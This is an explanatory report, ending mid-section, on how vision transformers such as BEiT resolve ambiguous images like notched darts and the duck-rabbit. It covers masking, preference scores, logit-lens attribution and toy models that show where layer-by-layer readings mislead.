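# Where vision transformers settle ambiguous images, and how single attention heads change the result

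## What it means for a vision transformer to settle an ambiguous image

An ambiguous image supports two or more incompatible interpretations. A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers that represent every patch. Its answer about an ambiguous image usually favours one interpretation. Researchers can inspect every number inside the network, so they can investigate how deep in the stack this preference arises and which components produce it. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs.

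### One region with two identities, one contour with two owners

The duck-rabbit drawing appeared in a German humour magazine in 1892, and Ludwig Wittgenstein later made it famous among philosophers. Its two long protrusions can be seen as either a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. Viewers see the animal in the same part of the page either way, and only which animal they see changes.

Rubin's vase, which the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin developed around 1915, has an ambiguous contour. A viewer sees either a white vase or two dark profiles facing each other, depending on which side of the contour looks like an object. That side becomes the figure and the other becomes the ground, an assignment vision scientists call figure-ground organization. In a review of a century of research on perceptual organization, Wagemans et al. (2012) describe the figure as the region that owns the border. The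 border gives the figure its shape, while the ground seems to continue behind the figure with no shape. The vase is an extreme case, but Peterson and Kimchi (2013) point out in *Perceptual Organization in Vision* that every border in the visual field is ambiguous in this way, because the visual system detects possible shapes on both sides and the viewer perceives one.

*Positive and negative hysteresis effects* notes that ambiguity also occurs in depth, motion, facial expression and the meaning of words. For experiments on neural networks, though, the contrast between the duck-rabbit and the vase matters most. "Duck" and "rabbit" are categories, so a test needs a model whose outputs include categories or words. A figure-ground conflict like the vase can concern a single patch (does this square belong to the object or to the background?), and a model trained without category labels can still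 give an answer.

### The human preference for convex figures

People tend to see a region whose parts bulge outward (convex) as the figure, rather than a neighbouring region whose parts curve inward (concave). Kanizsa and Gerbino (1976) showed observers rows of alternating black and white regions, some convex and some concave. According to Wagemans et al., observers saw the convex regions as figures on about 90% of trials, with long viewing times. Peterson and Salvagio (2008), in *Inhibitory competition in figure-ground perception*, cut the exposure to 100 milliseconds and varied the number of regions. Observers still saw the convex regions as figures on 89% of trials with eight regions, but on only 57% with two, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The rate rose with the number of regions only when the concave regions all had the same colour. The convexity preference is therefore weak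 at a single border, and much of its apparent strength comes from the rest of the display.

Psychologists also use the word "convex" loosely. In geometry, a shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A region with several bulges fails that test, but psychologists routinely call it convex. Tanrıkulu and Singh (2024) found in *Everyone knows what convexity is* that the field has used the term for decades without a unified formal definition.

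These displays also differ from the tests that researchers give to networks. People viewing the displays judge which of two visible regions is the figure, whereas a network that fills in missing patches must predict the shape of a hidden part. The term "convexity prior" covers a preference for convex shapes in both tasks, but the percentages above apply only to visible regions. For hidden parts, the closest human evidence in Wagemans et al. is an experiment by Liu, Jacobs and Basri (1999), in which people judged the relative depth of two fragments of a partly hidden contour. This judgment gets harder when the fragments group into one object. People needed larger depth differences when the fragments could complete a convex shape than when the completion required a concavity, which suggests that the visual system groups fragments more readily into convex wholes.

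### Why a network cannot alternate

Scientific American's *Ambiguities and Perception* (2007) describes how a person who knows both interpretations of Rubin's vase sees only one at a time, but flips between them while the picture stays the same. This flipping is less automatic than textbooks imply. According to *Children struggle beyond preschool-age in a continuous version of the ambiguous figures*, adults who do not know that a figure is ambiguous rarely reverse it, and only about half find the second interpretation once they know there is one.

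Even a percept that seems immediate takes time to form. In *Backward masking implicates cortico-cortical recurrent processes in convex figure context effects*, Peterson and Campbell (2023) showed convex-concave displays for 100 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask meant to disrupt any processing still under way. With eight regions, convex reports rose from 57% when the mask came immediately to 71% when it came 100 milliseconds later. With two regions, they stayed between 52% and 55%. Peterson and Campbell take this as evidence for recurrent processing, in which higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones. The inference is indirect because the mask disrupts more than one thing, but it fits their view that a display can be ambiguous during processing without ever looking ambiguous.

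A standard vision transformer has no such feedback. In a forward pass, the single run from image to output, each layer passes its result only to the layer above. With the random layer-skipping used in training switched off, the same image gives the same numbers every time. The output may give both interpretations a substantial probability, but it cannot switch between them as a viewer's percept does. "When" the network settles an image therefore means after how many layers.

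### From patches to an output

BEiT, the model in this report's central case, follows a standard design. *BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called the patch's embedding. The network adds a second vector to this embedding to encode the patch's position in the grid, because the layers would otherwise have no record of it. An extra vector that corresponds to no patch goes at the front of the sequence.

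The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with two sublayers. The first is attention, the only place where information moves between patches. BEiT has 12 attention heads per layer, which work in parallel. For each patch, a head weights every patch by how well its "key" vector matches the receiving patch's "query" vector. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and a final matrix maps the result back to 768 numbers. The second sublayer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-step network that works on each patch separately. It expands each vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses it back to 768.

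Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at a patch position is the residual stream. Since the output of an attention sublayer is itself a sum over heads, the final vector at a patch splits into named pieces:

final vector = embedding + 144 head outputs + 12 MLP outputs

Apart from constant terms, and before a final normalization rescales the total, the model's final representation is a sum of terms that includes one from each attention head. This makes it possible to single out one head. Researchers usually count layers and heads from zero, so L0H9 is head 9 of layer 0, the lowest layer. However, each term depends on the ones below it. A head in layer 0 adds one term directly and also changes the input of every later layer.

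The output layer, which comes last, is a matrix that multiplies the final vector and returns one score, or logit, for each possible answer. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The preference score is the logit for one interpretation minus the logit for the other, and it is zero when the model favours neither. The model's "choice" means only the sign of that score at the output.

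### BEiT's training task

Bao and colleagues trained BEiT without labels on the 1.2 million ImageNet-1K training images. They hid about 40% of the patches in each image (at most 75 of the 196), mostly in contiguous blocks of 16 or more. They replaced each hidden patch with the same learned "mask" vector and trained the network to predict what was missing.

BEiT predicted a discrete visual token for each hidden patch, rather than the patch's pixels. A separate network, the tokenizer, had already learned to summarize images with a codebook of 8,192 tokens, and it assigned one to each patch of the complete image. BEiT's task was therefore a classification problem with 8,192 classes. Bao and colleagues argue that predicting raw pixels directs a model's capacity toward fine local detail. In a comparison with shorter training, the version that predicted tokens reached 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet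 after fine-tuning, against 81.0% for one that predicted pixels.

The codebook has another advantage for ambiguous images. If a hidden patch is equally likely to be black or white, a model that minimizes squared error over pixels does best by predicting grey, which matches neither interpretation. BEiT's output has separate logits for tokens that stand for dark and light patches, and their difference can serve as a preference score. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) use this approach when they hide the notch of a dart-shaped figure and compare the tokens that would fill it with those that would leave it open. The duck-rabbit cannot be scored this way, because no visual token means "duck". To measure which animal BEiT favours, a researcher must first add a classifier and train it on labelled images.

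*Teaching Matters* (2022) notes that BEiT has no separate decoder network, unlike MAE, a related model that reconstructs pixels. BEiT's 12 layers therefore cover the whole route from image to prediction, with only the output layer after them. A hidden patch enters layer 0 with no image content, only the mask vector and its position, so whatever later distinguishes one interpretation from the other at that patch must have come from visible patches through attention heads.

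### Three meanings of "settled at layer k"

The most direct method is to apply the output layer early. A researcher takes the residual stream after layer k, multiplies it by the output matrix as if the network ended there, and computes the preference score. Under this method, called output projection, the image is settled at the first layer where the score is clearly different from zero. The researcher has to specify how large the difference must be and whether the preference must last. A score that turns positive at layer 4, negative at layer 7 and positive again at layer 11 first shows a preference at layer 4, but the preference isn't stable until layer 11 at the earliest. A score of zero at a middle layer rules out a preference only along the directions that the output matrix uses.

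A researcher can search the other directions with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations across many images to predict the model's final choice. By this measure, an image is settled at the first layer where the prediction succeeds on new images. Success shows that the information is present at that layer, but later layers may never use it.

The remaining meaning is causal. The researcher changes the evidence for the competing interpretations partway through the network, for instance by replacing the activations of the visible patches with those from an image that favours the other interpretation. The image is settled under intervention at layer k if changes made before layer k alter the model's choice and later changes do not. The intervention must leave the hidden patch's own vector alone, because overwriting that vector can reverse the answer at any layer.

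A toy network shows how far apart these can be. It has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and one hidden patch. The visible patches carry evidence of strength 3 for a convex completion and 1 for a concave one, though these strengths vary between images. In layer 1, a head writes the difference, +2, into a slot of the hidden patch's vector that no later component uses. In layer 3, another head computes the same difference from the visible patches and writes it into a second slot. In layer 5, the MLP copies the second slot into the only slot that the output matrix uses. The intervention swaps the two strengths in the visible patches, so a head reading them would now compute −2.

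| Layer | Score by output projection after this layer | Can a probe on the hidden patch decode the choice after this layer? | Final score if the evidence is swapped just before this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | yes | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | yes | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | yes | +2 |
| 5 | +2 | yes | +2 |

The image is settled at layer 1 when measured with the probe, at layer 3 with intervention and at layer 5 with output projection. All three answers are correct, but the probe found a copy that doesn't affect the result. After a swap just before layer 2, the unused slot still holds +2 while the network's final score is −2. The probe's answer also depends on where it is placed. On the visible patches, it could have decoded the choice before layer 0, since both strengths are already in those patches.

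In real networks, evidence is spread over many patches and heads, and there may be no single layer at which interventions stop working. Still, published results already differ in a similar way. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), probes on 25 models decoded figure and ground best from the middle layers, although the labels came from the true outlines of objects in photographs, not from the models' choices. Arnold and Gröbner, using output projection on BEiT, found no clear preference until the last layer, yet scaling down a single head in layer 0 shifted the result. This shows that the result depends on that head. To find the layer where the model settles the image, they would have had to alter the concave evidence itself at successive layers and see where this stopped affecting the result, which they did not do.

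## Making test images with two interpretations and scoring the choice

A test image needs two interpretations that are both plausible to the model and that the researcher can recognize in the model's output. The two completions of Arnold and Gröbner's dart are recognizable because they differ in brightness, which BEiT's tokens can represent.

### The dart and its notch

A dart is a four-sided shape with one corner pushed inward, like an arrowhead with a notch in its base. Arnold and Gröbner generated 10,000 images of black darts on a white background. They varied position, orientation, scale and angles at random, so that no single placement could account for the result. For each dart S they computed the convex hull H(S), the smallest convex shape that contains it, and defined the conflict region as

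M = H(S) \ S

The backslash means "everything in the first shape that is outside the second". The hull of a dart is a triangle, and M is the notch.

An example dart has corners at (0, 6), (−4, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 0). Its hull is the triangle with corners (0, 6), (−4, 0) and (4, 0), which has an area of 8 × 6 / 2 = 24. The notch is the triangle below the inner corner, with an area of 8 × 2 / 2 = 8. The dart's area is therefore 24 − 8 = 16.

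Arnold and Gröbner replaced the patches corresponding to M with BEiT's mask vector and let the model fill them in. Dark tokens complete the triangle (the convex interpretation), while light tokens leave the notch open (the concave interpretation).

### What the mask hides

BEiT can hide only whole patches, but the notch has slanted edges. Suppose that one unit in the example equals the side of a patch and that the dart's base lies on a grid line. The notch then touches 12 patches. Four lie entirely inside it, and the other eight contain part of its edge. A researcher has to decide which of these to hide:

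| Patches hidden | Number | Dart area hidden | Notch area still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that touch the notch | 12 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Those more than half inside it | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Those entirely inside it | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Under the first rule, every patch that touches the notch is hidden. A dart and its hull differ only inside the notch, so the two shapes would leave the same visible pixels, and the model would have no visible evidence of a notch to override. Only the outline of the mask would suggest one, and BEiT's training gave it no basis for learning to use that cue, because the training masks were rectangular blocks at random positions. Under the last rule, the whole inner edge stays visible, and a model that continued it would leave the notch open.

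Arnold and Gröbner do not say how they treated partly covered patches. They describe the hidden region as a "patch-wise set difference" between the dart and its hull. If that means the patches that the hull touches minus those that the dart touches, it fits the last rule best. The choice matters because they interpret a dark notch as a sign that the convexity prior outweighed local evidence, and the mask determines how much local evidence there was. That amount also varies from dart to dart, since a dart at a random angle lines up differently with the grid.

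### From tokens to a preference score

Many of the 8,192 tokens can stand for a dark patch, and many for a light one. Arnold and Gröbner therefore defined two sets of tokens. The figure set corresponds to the black pixels of the completed triangle and the ground set to the white pixels of the open notch. With sets instead of single tokens, the preference score at a hidden patch becomes

preference score = average logit in the figure set − average logit in the ground set

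A positive score indicates the convex completion. Arnold and Gröbner's formula subtracts one set's logits from the other's without stating whether they add or average within each set. Adding is unsafe if the sets differ in size. For example, if the figure set has two tokens with logits 3 and 1, and the ground set has three with logits 2, 1 and 0, both methods give a score of +1. Adding 10 to every logit in the codebook leaves the softmax probabilities and the difference in averages unchanged, but the difference in sums drops to 24 − 33 = −9.

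Averaging the logits can also favour the less probable completion. If the figure logits are 4 and −4 and the ground logits are 1 and 1, the score is −1, which favours the concave completion, even though the figure set has about ten times the probability of the ground set because of its one strong token. Comparing total probabilities would avoid this, but that comparison isn't linear in the logits, and the search for a responsible head relies on a linear score to separate the heads' contributions.

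The sets also depend on the experimenter's judgment about which tokens count as dark or light. That judgment is hardest at the edge of the notch, where the correct patch for the concave interpretation has a slanted border through it. In the example, eight of the 12 patches that touch the notch have such a border, so neither an all-black nor an all-white token describes them. One way to check the sets is to run BEiT's tokenizer on the complete dart and on the complete triangle, then count how often the tokens it assigns to the notch belong to the expected set.

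### Why Arnold and Gröbner did not count flips

The simplest way to measure the effect of altering a head is to count the images on which the model's answer flips from convex to concave. Arnold and Gröbner decided against this because a visual token lacks the stable meaning of a word. The top token can change from one dark token to another while the picture stays almost the same. The probabilities can also change a lot without changing the top token.

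They instead compared the model's probabilities at the hidden patches with two idealized targets, one for each completion, using Jensen-Shannon similarity. The standard Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's distribution P and a target Q uses their average, R = (P + Q) / 2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(t) log₂ [P(t) / R(t)], summed over all tokens t

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity. The table below applies this to a simplified codebook with one token for dark and one for light, where each target has all its probability on one token.

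| Probability of dark / light / anything else | Similarity to convex target | Similarity to concave target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.30 / 0 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 / 0 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 / 0.12 / 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The two similarities move much closer together between the first row and the second, but "dark" remains the top answer, so counting flips would miss the change. Arnold and Gröbner plot each result by its two similarities, and the decision boundary is the diagonal where the similarities are equal.

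In the third row, the model has crossed the diagonal and is now slightly closer to the concave target, but most of its probability is on tokens that fit neither completion. An intervention that merely damaged the model could produce this result, so crossing the diagonal is good evidence of a concave completion only if the similarity to the concave target also rises. The preference score would not detect this problem because it ignores every token outside the two sets.

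### Could a bias toward dark patches pass for convexity?

In all of these images the convex completion is dark and the concave one is light, so a model that tended to fill any gap with black would score as convex even if it were insensitive to shape. Arnold and Gröbner describe no control for this, so the tests that follow are a proposal, not part of their design.

The most informative check is to invert the colours. With a white dart on a black background, convex completion requires light tokens. If the preference is the sum of a convexity effect C and a darkness effect D, the black dart gives C + D and the white dart gives C − D. Scores of +1.4 and −0.6 would mean C = 0.4 and D = 1.0, so most of the apparent convexity preference would be a preference for black. Real effects may not be additive, but if the preference changes sign when the colours are inverted, it can't be mainly about shape.

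Shapes with only one sensible answer would test the rest of the set-up. BEiT should predict dark when the same mask sits deep inside a solid triangle, and light when it sits on empty background. If BEiT fails either test, the token sets or the masks are at fault. It could easily fail, because it was trained on photographs with much larger gaps, and flat silhouettes with a few missing patches may be unlike those images.

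Masking the triangle's top corner would test whether the model just copies the brightness of neighbouring patches. Most of the area around that corner is light, but the triangle's two straight sides meet under the mask and enclose a dark tip. A model that restores the tip is doing more than copying. If the model doesn't restore it, its dark fillings of the notch may also come from copying, since the dark dart surrounds the notch on two sides.

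### Famous figures and memorization

The classic duck-rabbit drawing can test which animal a model favours, and there is more than a century of human data on it. But a model trained on images and captions from the web may have seen the drawing many times with text that names both animals. Its answer could then come from the captions rather than the drawing itself.

Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, addressed this problem in models that describe images in words. They cite earlier work in which such models reported illusions in pictures that only resembled famous illusions. None of the models they tested identified the duck-rabbit as an illusion when asked to describe it. This is reassuring, but a model could still have learned to answer "duck" without recalling that the picture is a famous illusion, so they repeated their tests on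 50 new duck-rabbits. The problem largely doesn't arise with Arnold and Gröbner's darts, because a program generated them at random and BEiT learned from photographs without captions.

New images also provide a sample. A result on one drawing may depend on a quirk of that drawing.

### Visual Anagrams

Takatsuki and colleagues made their images with a method from Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by estimating the noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. To make a picture that looks like a duck upright and a rabbit after a quarter turn, the method repeats four operations:

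1. Estimate the noise in the upright picture with the prompt for a duck.
2. Turn the picture by 90 degrees and estimate the noise with the prompt for a rabbit.
3. Turn the second estimate back and average it with the first.
4. Remove some of the averaged noise from the picture.

The method works only for certain transformations, because the diffusion model requires noise with particular statistics. Geng and colleagues show that the transformation must be orthogonal, which here means a linear change that preserves the noise distribution. Any rearrangement of pixels qualifies, including flips and quarter turns. A 45-degree turn with ordinary smoothing does not, because smoothing blends neighbouring pixels and makes their noise correlated.

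Generation does not reliably produce an image that works in both views. Geng and colleagues measured this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One of their measures, the concealment score, reflects how well CLIP distinguishes which prompt belongs to which view. For two views, a score of 0.5 means that CLIP cannot distinguish them at all. In a test of 500 flip illusions, the average was 0.567, and the best 5% scored above 0.679. Sometimes one prompt dominates, and occasionally the image generator draws the two subjects separately, which makes the image useless for studying a choice between them. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) describes related problems in faster generators, where the views favor different structures and the result can look like a forced mixture.

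Researchers therefore have to select from the images they generate. Takatsuki and colleagues generated 100 candidates, showed each view five times to a separate model, GPT-5-nano, and asked it to name the animal in one word. They kept the 50 pictures for which at least four of the five answers for each view fitted the intended animal.

These pictures are clear in their two intended orientations, so any ambiguity must come from the angles between them. Takatsuki and colleagues rotated each picture through those angles in small steps, recorded the model's probabilities for the two animals, and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve. The balance point is the angle at which the curve crosses 50%. They rejected fits that were too flat or had too few points on either side. For each of nine models, 37 to 44 of the 50 pictures had a usable balance point. The balance point is specific to each picture and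 model, so an image that is ambiguous for one model may be clear-cut for another at the same angle. The exclusions also bias the sample toward pictures on which the model changes its answer.

Each anagram needs controls that match its style. Takatsuki and colleagues made a version with a duck and a rabbit side by side, then erased one animal at a time to get duck-only and rabbit-only versions. The two-animal picture tests whether a model that names one animal in the ambiguous image names both when both are present. The single-animal pictures test whether a hint in the question can make the model report an animal that isn't there. A later section covers their results on the LLaVA family of models.

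### Same pixels, different input

Psychologists like anagrams because the two views contain identical pixels. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, selected six pairs from several thousand generated pictures, including a dog that becomes a boot. People found a target faster when it differed from its surroundings in animacy. To check whether orientation alone could explain this, they replaced each picture with a silhouette of its convex hull, which keeps the orientation and proportions but removes the identity. The advantage was 76 milliseconds with the pictures and 2 milliseconds with the silhouettes.

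That control worked for those pictures, but rotation can still introduce differences. *Centre-of-Mass Confounds Contribute to Familiar Size Stroop Effects* (Davis, 2026) examined an earlier set by the same two psychologists, in which each picture showed a large object in one orientation and a small object in the other. The large-object view always had the higher centre of mass. Davis made hard-to-recognize silhouettes with similar outlines and still found a 9-millisecond effect on judgments of image size, compared with 21 milliseconds in the original experiment. He concludes that centre of mass contributed to the original result but doesn't currently explain most of it.

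A vision transformer is even more sensitive to rotation. After a quarter turn, each patch of pixels lands at a different grid position and the pixels inside it change order, so both its position vector and its embedding change. At other angles, even the grouping of pixels into patches changes. The new orientation could therefore change the model's answer without any competition between duck and rabbit. Rotating ordinary pictures of ducks and of rabbits by the same angles would show how much the answer shifts when only one interpretation is available.

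### Graded series between two concepts

It's also possible to vary the evidence itself and leave the orientation alone. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, took CLIP's numerical representations of the prompts "a duck" and "a rabbit" and mixed them:

mixed prompt = (1 − w) × duck + w × rabbit

They gave mixtures with w from 0.3 to 0.7 to the image generator Stable Diffusion. With five values of w, six settings for how strongly the prompt guides the generator, and ten random starts for each combination, they obtained 300 images. People saw each image for half a second and chose between "duck" and "rabbit". Hu and colleagues analysed the answers of 19 participants, fitting a logistic curve to the rabbit answers:

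P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(w − w₀)])

Here w₀ is the balance point, where both answers are equally likely, and β is the steepness of the change. (The full fit also allows for occasional lapses.)

Hu and colleagues tested eight image classifiers on the same pictures. None had a general duck or rabbit label, so they averaged the probabilities of two duck labels and of three rabbit labels, then rescaled the two averages to sum to one. Like the token sets for the dart, this score doesn't show how much probability the two interpretations received in total. A classifier that gives the rabbit labels an average probability of 0.002 and the duck labels 0.001 counts as 67% in favour of rabbit, even though it assigns more than 99% of the probability to other labels.

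The classifiers balanced away from the midpoint of the mixture, w₀ = 0.5. Across the guidance settings, people balanced at w₀ between 0.469 and 0.494, close to the midpoint. The one vision transformer in the test, ViT-B/16, balanced between 0.427 and 0.455. It therefore needed less "rabbit" in the prompt than people did to answer rabbit, and it would already tend to answer rabbit for an image from the exact middle of the series. The classifiers' biases were generally smaller in a second series, from elephant to rabbit, so the gap also depends on the pair of animals.

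As a control, Hu and colleagues generated 120 images from the pure prompts. Seven classifiers identified all of them and the eighth missed one, so the shifted balance points don't come from a general inability to recognize generated ducks and rabbits. But this control doesn't establish that the images in the middle are ambiguous. A rabbit rate of 50% could come from ten images that each support both animals, or from five clear ducks and five clear rabbits. Some images might also resemble neither animal, leaving people to guess. Only the scores for individual images can separate these cases, and a study of how a network settles ambiguity needs each image to be balanced.

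A researcher could make a graded series of darts without an image generator by keeping the three outer corners of the example fixed and placing the inner corner at (0, h). The shape is a triangle at h = 0, and as h grows the notch deepens, with the notch's area equal to 4h. With the same patches hidden in every image and part of the inner edge left visible as evidence of concavity, the researcher could look for the depth at which BEiT's preference score crosses zero. Arnold and Gröbner varied the angles of their darts at random but did not report such a balance point. Their design shows which completion BEiT favours on average, but not how much visible evidence would change its choice.

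## Reading the choice layer by layer from the model's own output

BEiT favours the convex completion of the darts on average. To find the layer where this preference appears, Arnold and Gröbner used logit attribution, which applies the model's own output matrix to its internal activations. This method needs no extra training or labels and gives a score for every layer and component, but it detects only information that the output matrix can decode.

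### From a sum of vectors to a sum of scores

The final vector at a hidden patch is the sum of the patch's embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. The output matrix has one row of 768 numbers for each visual token. Arnold and Gröbner call this row the token's codebook vector. A token's logit is the dot product of its codebook vector with the final vector, plus the token's fixed bias.

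Subtracting the average row of the ground set (the light tokens) from the average row of the figure set (the dark tokens) gives a single direction, d. Leaving normalization aside for the moment,

preference score = d · (final vector) + constant = Σ d · c + constant

where the sum runs over all components c. The term d · c is the logit attribution of component c. A positive value means that the component directly favours the convex completion.

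The same calculation can be applied to the residual stream after layer k, which is a partial sum. It gives the score that would result if the later layers added nothing. This is the output projection described earlier, which language model researchers call the logit lens, a name from a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

The logit lens makes sense only at positions where the output matrix was trained to work. In a vision transformer that classifies images, that is usually the extra vector at the front of the sequence. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore apply it only there. BEiT's training objective covered only the hidden patches, so the masked notch is the right place to apply the lens.

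### Normalization and layer scaling

BEiT normalizes the final vector before the output matrix reads it. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned vector. If γ stands for the learned multipliers, the full decomposition is

preference score = Σ (γ ⊙ d) · (c − c̄) / σ + constant

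c̄ is the mean of the component's entries, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The constant combines the learned vector with the token biases and is the same for every image.

These terms add up to the exact score as long as each one uses the σ of the complete final vector. But σ depends on all the components, so removing a component can change the score by a different amount than its term. Suppose the sum before division is 4 and σ is 2, which gives a score of 2. A head that supplies 1 of the 4 has an attribution of 0.5. Removing its output from the final vector lowers the sum to 3, but if σ also falls to 1.5, the score stays at 2 and the head's direct effect is zero.

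*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, a language model. On average, attribution differed from the direct effect by 49% of the effect's size. The error fell to zero in a version of the model fine-tuned with a fixed number in place of σ. Such an error need not change the overall pattern. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared the logit lens with direct effects in the same model family and found largely similar results that differed in magnitude.

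Arnold and Gröbner's formula multiplies a head's output by the codebook matrix and includes no normalization. They describe the normalized final vector as a linear sum of component outputs, which is true only if σ is held fixed.

A researcher plotting the score across layers must also decide whether to apply the final normalization to earlier layers. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmselfsup.models.backbones.beit_vit*, a reimplementation of BEiT, this normalization comes only after the last layer. Without it, the score grows with the length of the residual vector. If the vector becomes ten times longer in the last layer and keeps its direction, the score and its spread across images also become ten times larger. Baroni and colleagues saw a large jump in GPT-2 models, where the length of the vector at the first text position grew from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Plotting the vector's length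 beside BEiT's preference curve would show whether such growth contributes to the curve's shape.

Some versions of BEiT also use layer scaling, which multiplies each sublayer's output, entry by entry, by a learned vector before adding it to the residual stream. The final vector is still a sum, but the attribution must use the scaled outputs, because ignoring the scales can reverse its sign. For example, in two dimensions, let d = (1, −1), let a head's raw output be (3, 2), and let the learned scales be 0.1 and 0.3. The raw output has an attribution of 3 − 2 = +1, but the head actually adds (0.3, 0.6), which has an attribution of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

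Bao and colleagues left layer scaling out of their main model but used it in a variant called BEiT+, which they pre-trained on a larger ImageNet collection of 14 million images. The model-sharing site Hugging Face distributes a base-size BEiT pre-trained on a collection of that size, including the layer that predicts visual tokens. Hugging Face's documentation gives 0.1 as the starting value of the scales for base-size models. Anyone analysing that download would probably have to include the scales. Arnold and Gröbner do not specify which version they used, and their formula has no layer scaling.

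### BEiT's curve

Arnold and Gröbner plotted the median attribution at the masked patches after each layer. It stays near zero through the early and middle layers and shifts clearly toward the convex completion only in the last. The variance also rises sharply there, partly because of a few outliers. They suggest that how strong the preference is depends on the dart's geometry, such as how sharp its angles are. Since a program generated the darts, they could test this by plotting the final score against each angle.

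They interpret the flat part of the curve as competition in which neither completion dominates, but a score near zero is weak evidence for that. Two strong signals that cancel would give zero, but the dark and light logits may also be close together because little information about the shape has reached the hidden patches, which all start with the same mask vector. The score subtracts one set of logits from the other, so it can't distinguish these cases. Examining the two sets separately could help, because dark and light tokens should both score well above the rest of the codebook if both completions are active candidates.

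A curve for unambiguous images, such as the solid triangles proposed earlier as a control, would help more. If BEiT's score for them also stays near zero until the last layer, the flat curve for ambiguous images reflects how BEiT forms predictions in general and isn't evidence of competition. Arnold and Gröbner don't report this comparison.

They also projected the whole output of each attention and MLP sublayer and found no significant direct effect at any depth. This is puzzling given the late shift, because the last layer changes the residual stream only by adding the outputs of its two sublayers. If neither output had any component along d for a given image, that image's unnormalized score could not change.

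This may be partly because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. Suppose the last attention sublayer contributes +2, 0 and 0 to the scores of three darts, and the last MLP contributes 0, +2 and 0. Each sublayer's median contribution is 0, but the totals are +2, +2 and 0, with a median of +2. The sublayer effects could also be real but too variable to count as significant, or the curves could treat normalization differently. Adding up the contributions for individual darts would show which explanation holds.

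### An abrupt change or a gradual one?

Arnold and Gröbner describe the same result in two ways. In their summary, figure-ground organization stays ambiguous through the early and intermediate layers and "resolves abruptly in later layers". In their analysis of the curve, they argue that the bias "accumulates collectively and gradually across the entire depth" until it pushes the residual stream past a decision threshold.

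The two descriptions conflict if both concern the direction d. Apart from normalization, the curve is a running total of everything written along d. If each of the 12 layers added 0.25, the score would climb from 0.25 to 3. A median that stays near zero until the last layer is therefore evidence against steady accumulation, unless the steps are too small to see on the plot. Arnold and Gröbner point out that sublayer contributions often oscillate or partly cancel, but contributions that cancel don't accumulate. The output layer also has no threshold that could turn a slow build-up into a jump, since the score changes in proportion to what the layers add.

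Information could still build up in directions that d does not measure, and the last layer could then convert it into a preference for dark tokens. Both descriptions would then be true, but we cannot tell from the curve whether this happens.

### Two models with the same curve

Two toy models, A and B, each have six layers and one hidden patch, like the earlier toy network. The visible patches again carry evidence of strength 3 for the convex completion and 1 for the concave one. The hidden patch's vector has two slots, and the output matrix uses only the first, so d = (1, 0). Neither model uses normalization.

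In model A, layers 0 to 4 add nothing. In layer 5, a head compares the two strengths in the visible patches and writes the difference, +2, into the first slot.

In model B, a head in layer 0 makes the comparison and writes +2 into the second slot. The next four layers add nothing. In layer 5, a head attends to the hidden patch itself and copies the second slot into the first.

| After layer | Vector in model A | Score in model A | Vector in model B | Score in model B |
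|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 5 | (2, 0) | +2 | (2, 2) | +2 |

Models A and B have identical curves and identical component attributions, with +2 for a head in layer 5 and 0 for everything else. Yet model A weighs the evidence in its last layer, while model B does so in its first.

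Interventions distinguish model A from model B. Removing all the heads in layer 0 lowers the final score to 0 in model B and changes nothing in model A. Swapping the strengths in the visible patches just before layer 3 changes the score from +2 to −2 in model A but leaves it at +2 in model B. The layer-0 head in model B therefore has a total effect of 2 and a direct effect of 0.

Arnold and Gröbner hypothesize that an early head seeds the convex preference, which is close to model B. They base this on attributions for single heads and on the effect of scaling one of them. The layer curve alone fits model A just as well. *PatchLens* (2026) warns of the same limitation in language models, where information that later layers rely on may never appear among the logit lens's top-ranked tokens.

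### Why early layers are hard to read

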